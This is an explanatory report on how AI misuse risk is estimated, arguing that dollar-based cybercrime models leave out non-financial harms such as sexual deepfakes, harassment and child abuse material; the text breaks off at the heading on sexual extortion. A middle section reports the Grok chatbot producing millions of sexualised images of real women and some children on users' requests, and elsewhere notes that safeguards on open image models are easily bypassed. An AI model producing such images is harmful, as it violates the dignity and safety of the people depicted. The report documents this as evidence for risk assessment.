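# Counting non-financial harms in AI misuse risk assessment

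## How AI misuse risk is estimated and where harm enters

A misuse risk assessment is an estimate of the harm people could deliberately do with an AI model. AI companies, regulators and independent researchers make these estimates to decide what safeguards a model needs and who should have access to it. The method is most developed for cyberattacks, where researchers state harm in US dollars. Dollars are a much better measure of harm for some kinds of misuse than for others.

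An 86-year-old woman in Ontario lost $900,000 after a Facebook video that appeared to show Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, led her to put her life savings into a fraudulent cryptocurrency platform. The video was a deepfake, a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists both emotional and financial harm in its incident monitor entry on the case, *AI Deepfake Crypto Scam Defrauds Ontario Senior of $900,000* (2026).

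In Adelaide, an 18-year-old used AI to turn a teenager's graduation photo into pornography, which spread across several accounts on X. At a hearing in September 2026, the victim, by then 19, told the offender that the images were "fake, but the impact they had is painfully real", according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026). She said she felt sick whenever she saw the photo. He had pleaded guilty to four charges, none of them financial, and The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026) reported the outcome the following month. A tally of money lost would count $900,000 for the Ontario case and almost nothing for the Adelaide case.

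### From a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to turn a concern about a model into an estimate of annual harm. They start with a scenario that specifies who acts, against whom, and by what means. In the Ontario case, a fraudster targets an older saver with a fake video of a politician. Existing lists of attackers, targets and methods yield 560 combinations in cybersecurity alone, so the team keeps a small set that is plausible and has precedents, with a few novel ones for variety. The total excludes any harm from the scenarios left out, however large.

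The analysts then estimate baseline harm, the harm that this type of offence causes without the AI model. For example, fraudsters ran investment scams long before generative AI and would still run them without it. Most of the evidence comes from incident reports and historical rates.

Uplift, the increase the model causes, is harder to estimate because there is little direct evidence of how models affect real-world crime. Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores instead. They ask experts to imagine that a particular test task is the hardest one a model can solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given step of an attack. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and revise them. Each gives a best guess and a range, and a computer simulation draws from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible annual totals.

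Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the underlying arithmetic in one line:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. The analyst does this sum separately for each type of attack, once with AI assistance and once without. The harm that AI adds is the difference:

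additional harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Terms marked 1 describe the world with the AI model, and terms marked 0 describe the baseline. A model can therefore add harm by increasing the number of attempts, making attempts succeed more often, or making each successful attempt more harmful.

One row of their cyber calculation covers business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a colleague or supplier to divert a payment, and similar deceptions. At baseline they assume 2 million attempts a year, a 17% success rate and $250,000 of harm per success, which comes to $85 billion. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, would add 300,000 attempts, of which 20% would succeed. With the baseline attempts unchanged and harm per success (h) still at $250,000, that makes 60,000 more successes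 and $15 billion more harm.

These inputs are illustrative. Anterola and colleagues state that they chose them so that ten types of attack would add up to a published estimate of global cybercrime damage. The inputs also leave out any help the same model would give defenders, so the result is gross rather than net harm. The structure is more useful than the figures because an assessor using it must specify which term the AI model changes and by how much.

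Applying the formula to sexual deepfakes also requires deciding what counts as a "success". It could be when an offender makes an image, when the offender shares it, or when the victim finds out. Counting only shared images gives fewer successes than counting every generated image, but a higher average harm. Either approach can work, provided that h refers to the same event as N and P.

### Marginal risk and release conditions

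The additional harm in the formula depends on what the assessor compares the model with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond existing technology, other models or some other stated reference point. Under their framework, an assessor identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, presents evidence of added risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. They applied it to open models, whose weights (the numerical files that make a model work) anyone can download.

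They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had tools for the job and defenders could use the same models. The marginal risk from sexual images altered without consent was considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models added to the risk because users could tune them to depict a particular person and pass the tuned version to people with no technical skill.

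That judgement dates from February 2024, and the baseline has since changed because offenders now have access to the image models that were new then. A company that compares its next image model with those could report a small marginal risk even while the total harm from such images remains large. If it compared the same model with a world without image generators, it would report a much larger marginal risk. Both estimates can be correct, so a marginal risk means little unless the assessor states the baseline.

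Risk depends as much on access to a model as on its capability. Anterola and colleagues account for access with an exposure multiplier, which scales the additional harm up or down according to how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for ordinary public access through an online service that the developer controls. The results for their Mythos-level example, across all ten types of cyberattack, are as follows.

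| Release condition | Who can use the model | Exposure multiplier | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | Anyone who signs up to the service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | The same people, with some requests blocked | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | Users the developer has vetted | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
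| Internal use | The developer's own staff | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Safeguards enter the calculation through this multiplier. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the share of would-be attackers who get access, how much of the model's capability they can still use, how fast they can work, and how often the developer fails to detect them, then adds an allowance for leaks, such as theft of the model. Where the table gives a range, the value depends on the attacker. Under trusted access, a petty criminal will rarely pass an identity check, but a state agency can pose as a legitimate customer.

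The multipliers are also guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. There is little reason to expect the multiplier of 2 for open weights in cyberattacks to hold for sexual deepfakes. If a public service blocks nearly all requests to undress a real person, and a downloaded model blocks none, the true ratio could be far higher. Kapoor and colleagues note that users can easily get around the safeguards on open image models, and that many of these models run on a laptop or phone. They also stress that open release is irreversible, because a developer cannot recall a file that people have already copied.

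These estimates do not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh the benefits of open release against the added risk. A later section covers how laws and company policies turn such estimates into limits.

### The unit of harm

In N × P × h, h does not have to be an amount of money. Murray and colleagues let whoever builds the model choose the type of harm and its unit, and for cyberattacks they use economic damage in dollars. Anterola and colleagues also use economic damage in dollars for cyberattacks, but they use casualties for biological attacks. They could convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, the amount government agencies assign to the benefit of preventing one death. They prefer casualties because this avoids "adding a contestable conversion parameter".

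An assessment can detect only the harms that its unit measures. If h means dollars lost, then h for the Adelaide case is roughly zero, and N × P × 0 is zero whether a model leads to ten such images or ten million. Better data on how many attempts occur or how often they succeed cannot fix this. The unit also affects what evidence analysts collect. When Murray and colleagues ask experts how AI might worsen the impact of a cyberattack, their example is the size of the ransom. An expert answering that question has no reason to estimate how frightened the victims would be.

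An assessor could avoid the problem by not using numbers. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that sexual deepfakes pose considerable marginal risk, and they mention the emotional and psychological harm without measuring it. But nobody can add such a conclusion to an estimate of fraud losses. Murray and colleagues also object that a prediction that harm will rise "significantly" is very hard to prove wrong, whereas a prediction that it will rise tenfold can be checked.

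Assessors who want numbers need to distinguish financial loss, monetised harm and unmonetised harm, all of which appear in the Ontario case. The victim's financial loss is the $900,000 plus anything she had to spend because of the fraud, such as a lawyer's fee. Her distress is a non-financial harm. An analyst might monetise it by judging a year of severe anxiety to be as bad as losing $30,000, a figure invented here for illustration. That figure is a judgement about how bad the year was, and nobody paid it. The analyst could also leave the distress unmonetised and measure the number of people with severe anxiety, how long it lasted, or the amount of health they lost, which health economists count in quality-adjusted life years.

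Financial loss and monetised harm are easily confused because both are expressed in dollars. A total of $15 billion might consist entirely of stolen money, or it might include a large allowance for suffering, and a reader can tell which only from the definition of h. Dollar-only accounting here means measuring harm by financial losses and spending alone, so a total that includes monetised distress is not dollar-only, even though it is in dollars. A therapist's bill is a financial loss, even though distress is the reason for it. The bill is also a poor guide to the distress, since a victim who cannot afford therapy has no bill.

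### Counting offences and weighting them

An assessor who covers several types of offence has to decide how to combine them. They can count the offences, which treats every offence as equal, or multiply each one by a harm weight before adding them up. In a dollar-based model, the weight is the dollar value of h.

The two approaches can lead to very different conclusions from the same data. The baseline figures in Anterola and colleagues' cyber model imply about 10.5 million successful attacks a year. Roughly three quarters of these are phishing attacks that steal passwords or take over accounts, but at $10,000 each they account for only 16% of the harm. Ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies are about one in 400 successful attacks, but at $4 million each they account for 20% of the harm.

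Financial crimes can be weighted by the amount of money lost. Sexual deepfakes and harassment mostly cannot, but an assessment that does not explicitly choose a weight for them still assigns one. A simple count gives each of them the same weight as a fraud, while a total of financial losses gives them a weight of zero or close to it.

Sometimes a rough idea of how much weight to give non-financial harm is enough. Suppose that one AI model would add 1,000 frauds a year with an average loss of $5,000, and that another would add 10,000 sexual deepfakes a year that cost their victims no money. Measured by financial loss, the first model does $5 million of harm and the second does none. The ranking reverses if each deepfake does harm worth more than $500, or more than $600 if each fraud also causes distress worth $1,000. An assessor who is confident that the harm of a deepfake is well above $600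 can rank the two models without settling on an exact figure.

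## What dollar-based estimates count and what they leave out

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers wrote the report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, to give AI companies and governments a baseline. Without one, nobody can tell how much harm a model does if it increases cybercrime by 10%.

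The estimate covers only money lost or spent, so it is an example of dollar-only accounting. It has three components.

| Component | Estimate per year | Main evidence | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money taken from individuals | $200 billion | A 2020 survey of about 10,000 US adults | The offences in the survey are 30% of cybercrime against individuals |
| Business losses and the cost of responding to attacks | $200 billion | A UK government survey of 2,180 businesses | A year of attacks costs three times as much as the worst one |
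| Spending on defence | $100 billion | Market researchers' figures for security spending | Half of that spending is for prevention |

Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 earlier sources, whose totals ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. One of the highest came from a 2018 model by RAND, a US research organisation, which put the cost at $22.5 trillion, or roughly 22% of world GDP. RAND applied the rate of loss from about 900 recorded incidents, most of them unusually costly, to whole industries. Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys of large random samples, because these also include victims who never reported the crime.

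### How survey answers become a global total

In the UK survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16% suffered a material consequence such as stolen money or lost files, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures and converting to dollars gives about $726 per business, including those that lost nothing. The estimate then multiplies this by 3 to allow for other incidents, by 1.4 million UK businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the UK economy to the world economy. The result is about $175 billion, rounded up to $200 billion.

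The factor of 3 is a judgement. Businesses that noticed any attack averaged about 20 a year. If only the worst one cost anything, the global figure would fall to about $60 billion, and if all 20 cost the same, it would rise to about $1.2 trillion. According to the paper, the true figure is probably nearer the low end, because a few bad incidents probably account for most of the cost.

For individuals, they use a survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles that asked about six offences, including card fraud, extortion and goods that never arrived. Losses averaged $49 per US adult, again counting people who lost nothing. The authors adjust this for inflation, divide by the share of cybercrime that the six offences represent, and scale up to the 267 million adults in the US and then to the world:

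global individual losses = $49 × 1.25 ÷ share covered × 267 million × 3.8

The choice of share makes a large difference, and the report is inconsistent about it. Its table of inputs lists 14%, but the formula printed below the table uses 30%. The formula gives about $207 billion with 30% and about $444 billion with 14%, but the table shows $240 billion instead. One passage describes the share in 2024 as similar to 30%, while another describes a fall from 30% in 2019 to 14% in 2024. The report cites an Appendix C for the 14%, but it has only Appendices A and B.

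Using 14% would raise the overall total from about $500 billion to about $740 billion. The higher total is still within the estimate's interval, so the error does not change the order of magnitude, but it is larger than the increases in cybercrime that the baseline is meant to help people judge.

Dividing by a share of offences also assumes that offences outside the survey cost as much on average as those inside it. The authors acknowledge that a share of losses might be more appropriate. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, the surveyed types of offence make up about 18% of complaints but only about 5% of losses, largely because the survey leaves out investment fraud. Using 5% would put individual losses above $1 trillion, which is probably too high because people who lose a lot of money are more likely to complain.

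### From the baseline to the harm that AI adds

Lukosiute and colleagues estimate the damage from AI by multiplying the baseline by the percentage by which AI increases it. On a baseline of $500 billion, a 20% increase adds $100 billion a year, a 2% increase adds $10 billion and a 0.2% increase adds $1 billion. They chose these three dollar increases because some company policies and laws use them as harm thresholds.

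The percentage increase in cybercrime needed to add $100 billion a year in costs depends heavily on the baseline. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, it would have to double. If it costs $1 trillion, a 10% increase would be enough. The paper also warns that the data are too poor for anyone to observe increases of this size directly. It suggests that a standing panel of experts look for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in how many people scam operations employ.

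*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) starts from individual attacks instead of a global total. The researchers, led by the non-profit SaferAI, applied the scenario method from the previous section to nine types of cyberattack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per success to get expected economic damage per year. The first two factors together make up N in the earlier formula. The steps in each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one type of attack. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers.

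The AI systems available at the time increased expected damage in seven of the nine models. All four numbers contributed to the increase, so AI seemed to help criminals carry out more and better attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and offer them mainly so that experts can see where they disagree.

Both approaches count harm to people only if it costs money. If attackers shut down a water supply, for example, the damage per success includes lost output and repair bills, but not the fear of residents who do not know whether their water is safe.

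### Four of six types of cybercrime are missing

Lukosiute and colleagues define their scope using a classification from the National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025). The US Congress asked for the classification because federal agencies lacked a shared definition of cybercrime. The classification has six categories, and the $500 billion estimate is meant to cover two of them.

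| Category | Examples | In the estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Acts against machines, data or systems | Ransomware, break-ins, data theft | Yes |
| Fraud and acts against property | Identity theft, investment fraud, romance scams | Yes |
| Nonsexual acts against individuals | Harassment, stalking, publishing someone's personal details to intimidate them | No |
| Sexual acts against individuals | Child sexual abuse material, sexual extortion, intimate image abuse | No |
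| Acts against groups | Unlawful hate speech, incitement to violence, online terrorism offences | No |
| Crimes in which technology is incidental | Luring someone online into a physical attack | No |

The National Academies panel defines both categories of acts against individuals by their purpose, to "instill fear or emotional distress in another person". The estimate therefore omits the offences that mainly cause non-financial harm. The Adelaide deepfake case would fall into the sexual category.

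The total may include some money paid to sexual blackmailers, even though sexual extortion belongs to an excluded category, because the survey of US adults asked about extortion in general. Any effect is small, since all extortion accounts for 88 cents of the $49 average loss, compared with $38 for bank and card fraud. The total counts only what victims of extortion pay, so it leaves out the months of fear a victim may live through and excludes victims who refuse to pay.

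### Quality of life counts as an indirect cost

The estimate also omits non-financial harm within the categories it covers. Lukosiute and colleagues divide the damage from cybercrime into direct losses, response costs, defence spending and indirect costs, then leave out the indirect costs. These include "death, or loss of life quality", which they describe as the health sector's equivalent of lost revenue. If ransomware shuts down a hospital, the estimate is meant to include the cost of restoring its computers but not the harm to patients whose treatment is late. Lukosiute and colleagues separately list the psychological trauma of fraud victims as a cost they could not quantify.

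Dollar-based estimates also leave out harm to the people forced to carry out scams. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia hold trafficked workers in compounds and make them defraud strangers online. Lukosiute and colleagues cite United Nations estimates of around 120,000 such workers in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia. The harm they want to measure includes the money these workers take from others, but not the violence and captivity the workers suffer. Criminals might need fewer workers if AI can run scams by itself, or want more if AI makes each one more profitable. A dollar total would not show whether the number of trafficked workers had risen or fallen.

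### Surveys that do not ask about money drop out

The decision to count money also determined which evidence the paper could use. The paper acknowledges that a large Dutch survey on online safety and crime is valuable for showing how common such offences are, but excludes it because the survey does not record how much money victims lost.

Using only dollar figures is sensible for estimating financial losses. The estimate becomes misleading when other people treat it as a general measure of harm, because it leaves out surveys that ask victims about fear or sleeplessness instead of money. A later section covers what such surveys have found about victims' distress.

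An Australian survey was also set aside, but for ordinary statistical reasons. Its average loss figure came from only 40 respondents, and its sample may have been partly self-selected.

### Scaling by GDP shrinks harm in poorer countries

The evidence on losses comes from the US and the UK. Losses elsewhere are estimated by assuming that losses are proportional to GDP. World GDP is 3.8 times US GDP, so US losses are multiplied by 3.8 to estimate world losses.

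For individuals, the calculation implies an average loss of about $204 per US adult and about $20 per adult in a country where income per adult is a tenth of the US level. If people in both countries are equally likely to become victims, each victim in the poorer country counts for a tenth as much harm.

Scaling harm by income is a reasonable first guess for stolen money, since criminals can only take what people have. It makes much less sense for distress. There is no reason to think a teenager in Lagos whose classmates share a fake nude image of her suffers a tenth as much as a teenager in Los Angeles would.

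An assessor who wanted to count victims instead of dollars would scale by population. The world has roughly 24 times as many people as the US, so the multiplier would be about six times the GDP-based one. Scaling by population has problems too, because a smaller share of people in poor countries are online. Lukosiute and colleagues recognise that exposure to cybercrime varies between countries and call for comparable surveys in more of them. Changing the unit may not remove the bias, since some methods of putting a money value on suffering also depend on income (discussed in a later section).

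### Wealthy victims and firms dominate

Differences in wealth also affect dollar-based estimates within countries, as FBI figures show for victims of the same offence, sexual extortion. In 2025, people under 20 filed 11,316 complaints and reported losses of $1.3 million, or about $115 per complaint. People aged 60 or over filed 6,121 complaints and reported losses of $14.9 million, or about $2,430 per complaint. Measured in dollars, one complaint from the older group counts as much as about 21 from the younger group.

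Older people may well suffer badly from this crime, but nothing suggests that they suffer 21 times as much. They have more money to hand over. The FBI also notes that offenders who target children often demand more images rather than money. A child who sends them has no financial loss.

About $300 billion of the $500 billion estimate is losses and spending by businesses and other organisations. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the UK survey collected cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, so including or missing one giant employer could change its average a lot.

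Precautions by companies and individuals are also treated differently. Security software that a company buys because it fears an attack counts as damage from cybercrime, but a pensioner's decision to stop banking online for fear of fraud is classed as an indirect cost and left out.

One data breach can expose the personal information of millions of people, and the National Academies panel questions whether it is fair to count the company that held the data as the only victim. The UK survey records what a breach costs the company, but not the worry of customers whose medical records or private messages are in a stranger's hands.

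### Complaints without a loss count for nothing

The FBI received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024, but only about 256,000 of them involved an actual loss of money, according to Lukosiute and colleagues. The other 600,000 or so (about 70%) added nothing to the $16.6 billion in reported losses.

In 2025, complaints to the FBI rose to 1,008,597 and losses to $20.9 billion. The FBI's average loss of $20,699 is total losses divided by all complaints, including those from people who lost no money. The average varies greatly by type of offence.

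| Type of complaint, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122.5 million | $1,370 |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | $27.7 million | $1,290 |
| Threats of violence | 4,826 | $9.5 million | $1,970 |
| Crimes against children | 7,239 | $6.7 million | $920 |

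Investment fraud and business email compromise together account for less than 10% of complaints but 56% of losses. Harassment and stalking account for about 2% of complaints and 0.1% of losses. The FBI adds the label "crimes against children" to complaints of any type, so that row overlaps with the others.

The 2025 report also counts 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million, 71% of which came from investment fraud. Of these complaints, 214 concerned the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. Their combined losses were $9,866, less than a tenth of the average loss in a single AI-related investment complaint. If a new AI model doubled the number of complaints about child sexual abuse or exploitation, an assessment based on financial losses would record less than $10,000 of additional harm.

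However, a complaint without a loss does not prove serious harm. Phishing and similar deceptive messages were the most common type of complaint in 2025, with 191,561 complaints, many of which may have come from people who only received a suspicious email. Counting every complaint equally would exaggerate the harm from phishing, just as counting dollars understates the harm from stalking.

Complaint data also miss many victims, probably more for some offences than for others. The FBI says that shame, fear and confusion often stop victims of sexual extortion from reporting it. To check their main estimate, Lukosiute and colleagues scaled the FBI's 2024 losses up to the whole world, assuming that 10% of victims report, and got about $630 billion. Using a single reporting rate for every offence will understate the offences that victims are most ashamed to report. Even the financial figures are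 incomplete, because the FBI's ransomware losses do not normally include lost business, wages or equipment, and some organisations report no amount.

### How well the reasons for the exclusions hold up

Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that the harms they leave unquantified "may well exceed the direct costs" in their estimate. They omit these harms mainly because they are hard to measure. They argue that established methods exist for estimating the economic damage from hacking and fraud, whereas estimates of indirect costs depend more on subjective judgement.

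Harm is difficult to quantify even in dollars, and the estimate depends on a good deal of subjective judgement. It required guesses about how much a year of attacks costs compared with the worst one, how much security spending is for prevention, and how losses vary between countries. The top of its interval is ten times the bottom. The experts who worked with Murray and colleagues also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage from an attack, than about the probability that an attack would succeed.

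Some data exist on the excluded offences. The National Academies panel describes additions to the main US crime survey that cover cyberbullying in schools and stalking, including online stalking. These surveys can show how many people experience an offence, but they lack an agreed harm weight for comparing a case of stalking with a case of fraud.

Financial losses have the important advantage that they can be checked. A bank statement can settle a disagreement about how much money a fraud victim lost, but people who agree on every fact about the victim may still disagree about how many dollars a month of fear is worth. This is a good reason to report financial and non-financial harm separately. It is a weaker reason to leave non-financial harm out, since that amounts to valuing it at zero, which Lukosiute and colleagues plainly do not believe is right.

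Discussions of AI and cybercrime often concentrate on hacking, but the paper also includes fraud, for two reasons. One is that criminals often use stolen data to commit fraud, which applies specifically to fraud. The other is that law enforcement agencies are worried about AI-enabled fraud and have already seen cases, which would also justify including offences the paper leaves out. The FBI reports a serious rise in cybercrime against minors, driven by sexual extortion, cyberbullying and online grooming, and it already receives complaints of child exploitation that involve AI.

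Whether the exclusions matter depends on how people use the estimate. If a government wants to know whether cybercrime does at least $100 billion of harm a year, the answer is still yes as long as the financial part is roughly right, because leaving out non-financial harm can only make the total too low. The omission also leads to an overestimate of how much cybercrime would have to increase to add $100 billion of harm. The calculated increase is 20%, but if the missing harms were worth another $500 billion and AI increased all types of cybercrime equally, 10% would be enough.

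AI is unlikely to increase all types of cybercrime equally. An image generator might greatly increase intimate image abuse while barely affecting fraud, and a model that writes convincing emails might do the reverse. Adding a fixed allowance for uncounted harm to the $500 billion baseline would not capture that difference, because the amount of uncounted harm depends on which offences each model makes more common.

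## AI misuse that harms people without taking much money

Much of the harm that dollar-based estimates miss comes from intimate image abuse of adults, sexual abuse material depicting children, sexual extortion, targeted harassment and impersonation. Fraud can also distress its victims, but in these offences the main harm is usually fear, humiliation or loss of control. Generative AI has made several of these offences easier to commit and has widened the range of people who can become victims.

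### Intimate image abuse of adults

An offender who wanted a fake sexual image of someone used to need a specialised tool, a photo of the victim and a separate place to publish the result. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that a chatbot built into a social network combines all of this in one public request. The offender needs no technical skill. An ordinary portrait is enough, so anyone with a photo online can become a victim.

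The largest survey of adults predates most of these tools. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. About 22.6% reported that someone had taken, altered, stolen, shared or threatened to share a sexual image of them without permission since they turned 18, and 8.0% said that someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way.

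The question behind the 8.0% figure covers pictures edited by hand as well as AI-made images. In an earlier study by Umbach and other researchers, only 1.2% of respondents said yes when asked about "deepfake" images. That figure could be too low, because some victims may not know the word or how the offender made the image. The true figure for AI-made images in 2023 probably lies between 1.2% and 8.0%.

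Men were more likely than women to report an altered image (9.4% against 6.6%), although the images that researchers find online mostly show women. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a study in which female entertainers were 99% of the targets on deepfake pornography sites. The two kinds of evidence measure different things, because a survey counts people who know about an image, even if a friend made it as a joke and never posted it, while a study of a website counts what strangers publish. Women in the survey also reported more serious effects, so a simple count of victims would hide much of the difference between the sexes.

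### The Grok episode

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where it answers requests in the same thread. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress or sexualise women and children in real photos. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

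Several groups tried to work out how many of these images were sexual. Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated the total from a random sample of 20,000 images. Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, after X had restricted what Grok would produce. They used an AI model to screen conversations in which Grok made an image, and one researcher then reviewed all 2,643 it flagged.

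| Analysis | Period | What it counts | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% of images | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Images of anyone in a sexual pose, revealing clothing or sexualised fluids | 65% of images | 3.0 million |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | 3% of conversations with an image | 1,526 in the sample |

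The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't show how much the restrictions reduced the abuse. CCDH counted any picture of a person in swimwear, whether or not that person had consented, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only requests to sexualise someone. In an alternative estimate, they excluded 57 of their 1,526 cases because the users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves, but this lowered the rate only from 3.05% to 2.94%. They also left out 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available, and X may have removed some of those images.

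AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate analysis of more than 20,000 Grok images, supports the view that the early figures were high. It reports that 53% of the images contained people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

The estimate for children is based on far fewer images. CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Even if the group judged every child's age correctly, random sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of those 101 images were still accessible on X on 15 January.

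These are numbers of images, not victims. Offenders may have made dozens of images of one woman, and some images show several people. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest sites for fake sexual videos, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person. Nobody has published a similar ratio for Grok, so the number of people it was used against in January could be anywhere from thousands to more than a million.

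In the sample studied by Fontana and colleagues, 86% of the conversations targeted a single person, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. Their AI model classed 23% of targets as private individuals, but this share is very uncertain because the model assigned the right public role in only 52% of the cases they checked. Offenders were easier to count. Of the 839 offenders, 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine people accounted for 20%.

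The episode also shows why it is hard to attribute uplift to a model's capability. The surge followed the release of an image-editing feature, but it also followed Musk's posts on 31 December, which included a Grok image of him in a bikini. Testing the model alone would have shown what it could draw, but not that it would be free to use, publish its output automatically and be publicized by the network's owner.

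### Sexual images of children

Child sexual abuse material includes AI-generated images and videos. Offenders can make these by altering an innocent photo of a child or images of earlier abuse. The offender may also be a child. Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, reported a survey of young people in *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Teenagers who admitted making fake nudes of others said they had found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media.

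The broadest survey of victims comes from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, with the police organisation INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT. *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (UNICEF, 2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. Interviewers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, and researchers combined the share who reported this abuse with population figures and estimates of how many children go online.

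In some of the countries the rate was 1 in 25, or about 40 children in a sample of 1,000. That is enough to show that the problem is not rare, but too few to measure small changes from year to year. The survey probably misses some victims, because it counts only children who knew about the image and were willing to tell an interviewer.

Thorn found a somewhat higher rate in the US, where 6% of teenagers said they had been direct victims and 10% said they personally knew one. Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025) notes that the whole survey covered 1,200 young people, so the 6% represents several dozen teenagers at most. Common Sense Media (2026) cites another US survey in which 12% of high school students had heard of sexual deepfakes depicting someone associated with their school. That figure is a poor measure of how many victims there are, because hundreds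 of students can hear about the same image.

Hotlines are another source of data, but their totals are easy to misread. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, assessed 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The IWF warns in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that the total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The size of the increase also depends heavily on what is counted. Videos rose more than 260-fold and reports containing AI material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, but the total number of AI-generated images and videos rose only from about 7,000 to about 8,000.

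The shift to video still matters because the AI videos show worse abuse. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* puts 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. AI videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos the IWF assessed in 2025.

In the US, technology companies and the public send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports with some connection to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports have nothing to do with people generating images, so the 22-fold increase from 2024 doesn't show how much image generation grew.

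| What the 2025 reports concerned | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scan of its training data | 1.1 million |
| Use of AI on an existing abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
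| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chat | 3,000 |

Amazon scanned billions of files from the public web before using them to train its models, and reported 1,098,047 possible matches for abuse material. This figure first looked like evidence of a large number of AI-made images. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, then discussed a news report that all of the matches were known images of real victims, which suggested that the training dataset was full of real abuse. Amazon staff later reviewed the matches and found that 99.6% were false positives. Only 4,376 were abuse material, and the company retracted the rest.

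Excluding Amazon's reports, the number rose roughly sixfold from 2024, and some of that increase may come from companies looking harder. NCMEC can identify far fewer victims. It knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated material in 2024 and 2025. The offenders often had access to the child in daily life. An assessor could use 275 as a firm minimum for the US hotline, but it is far too low as an estimate of all victims, given what children say in surveys.

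### Sexual extortion

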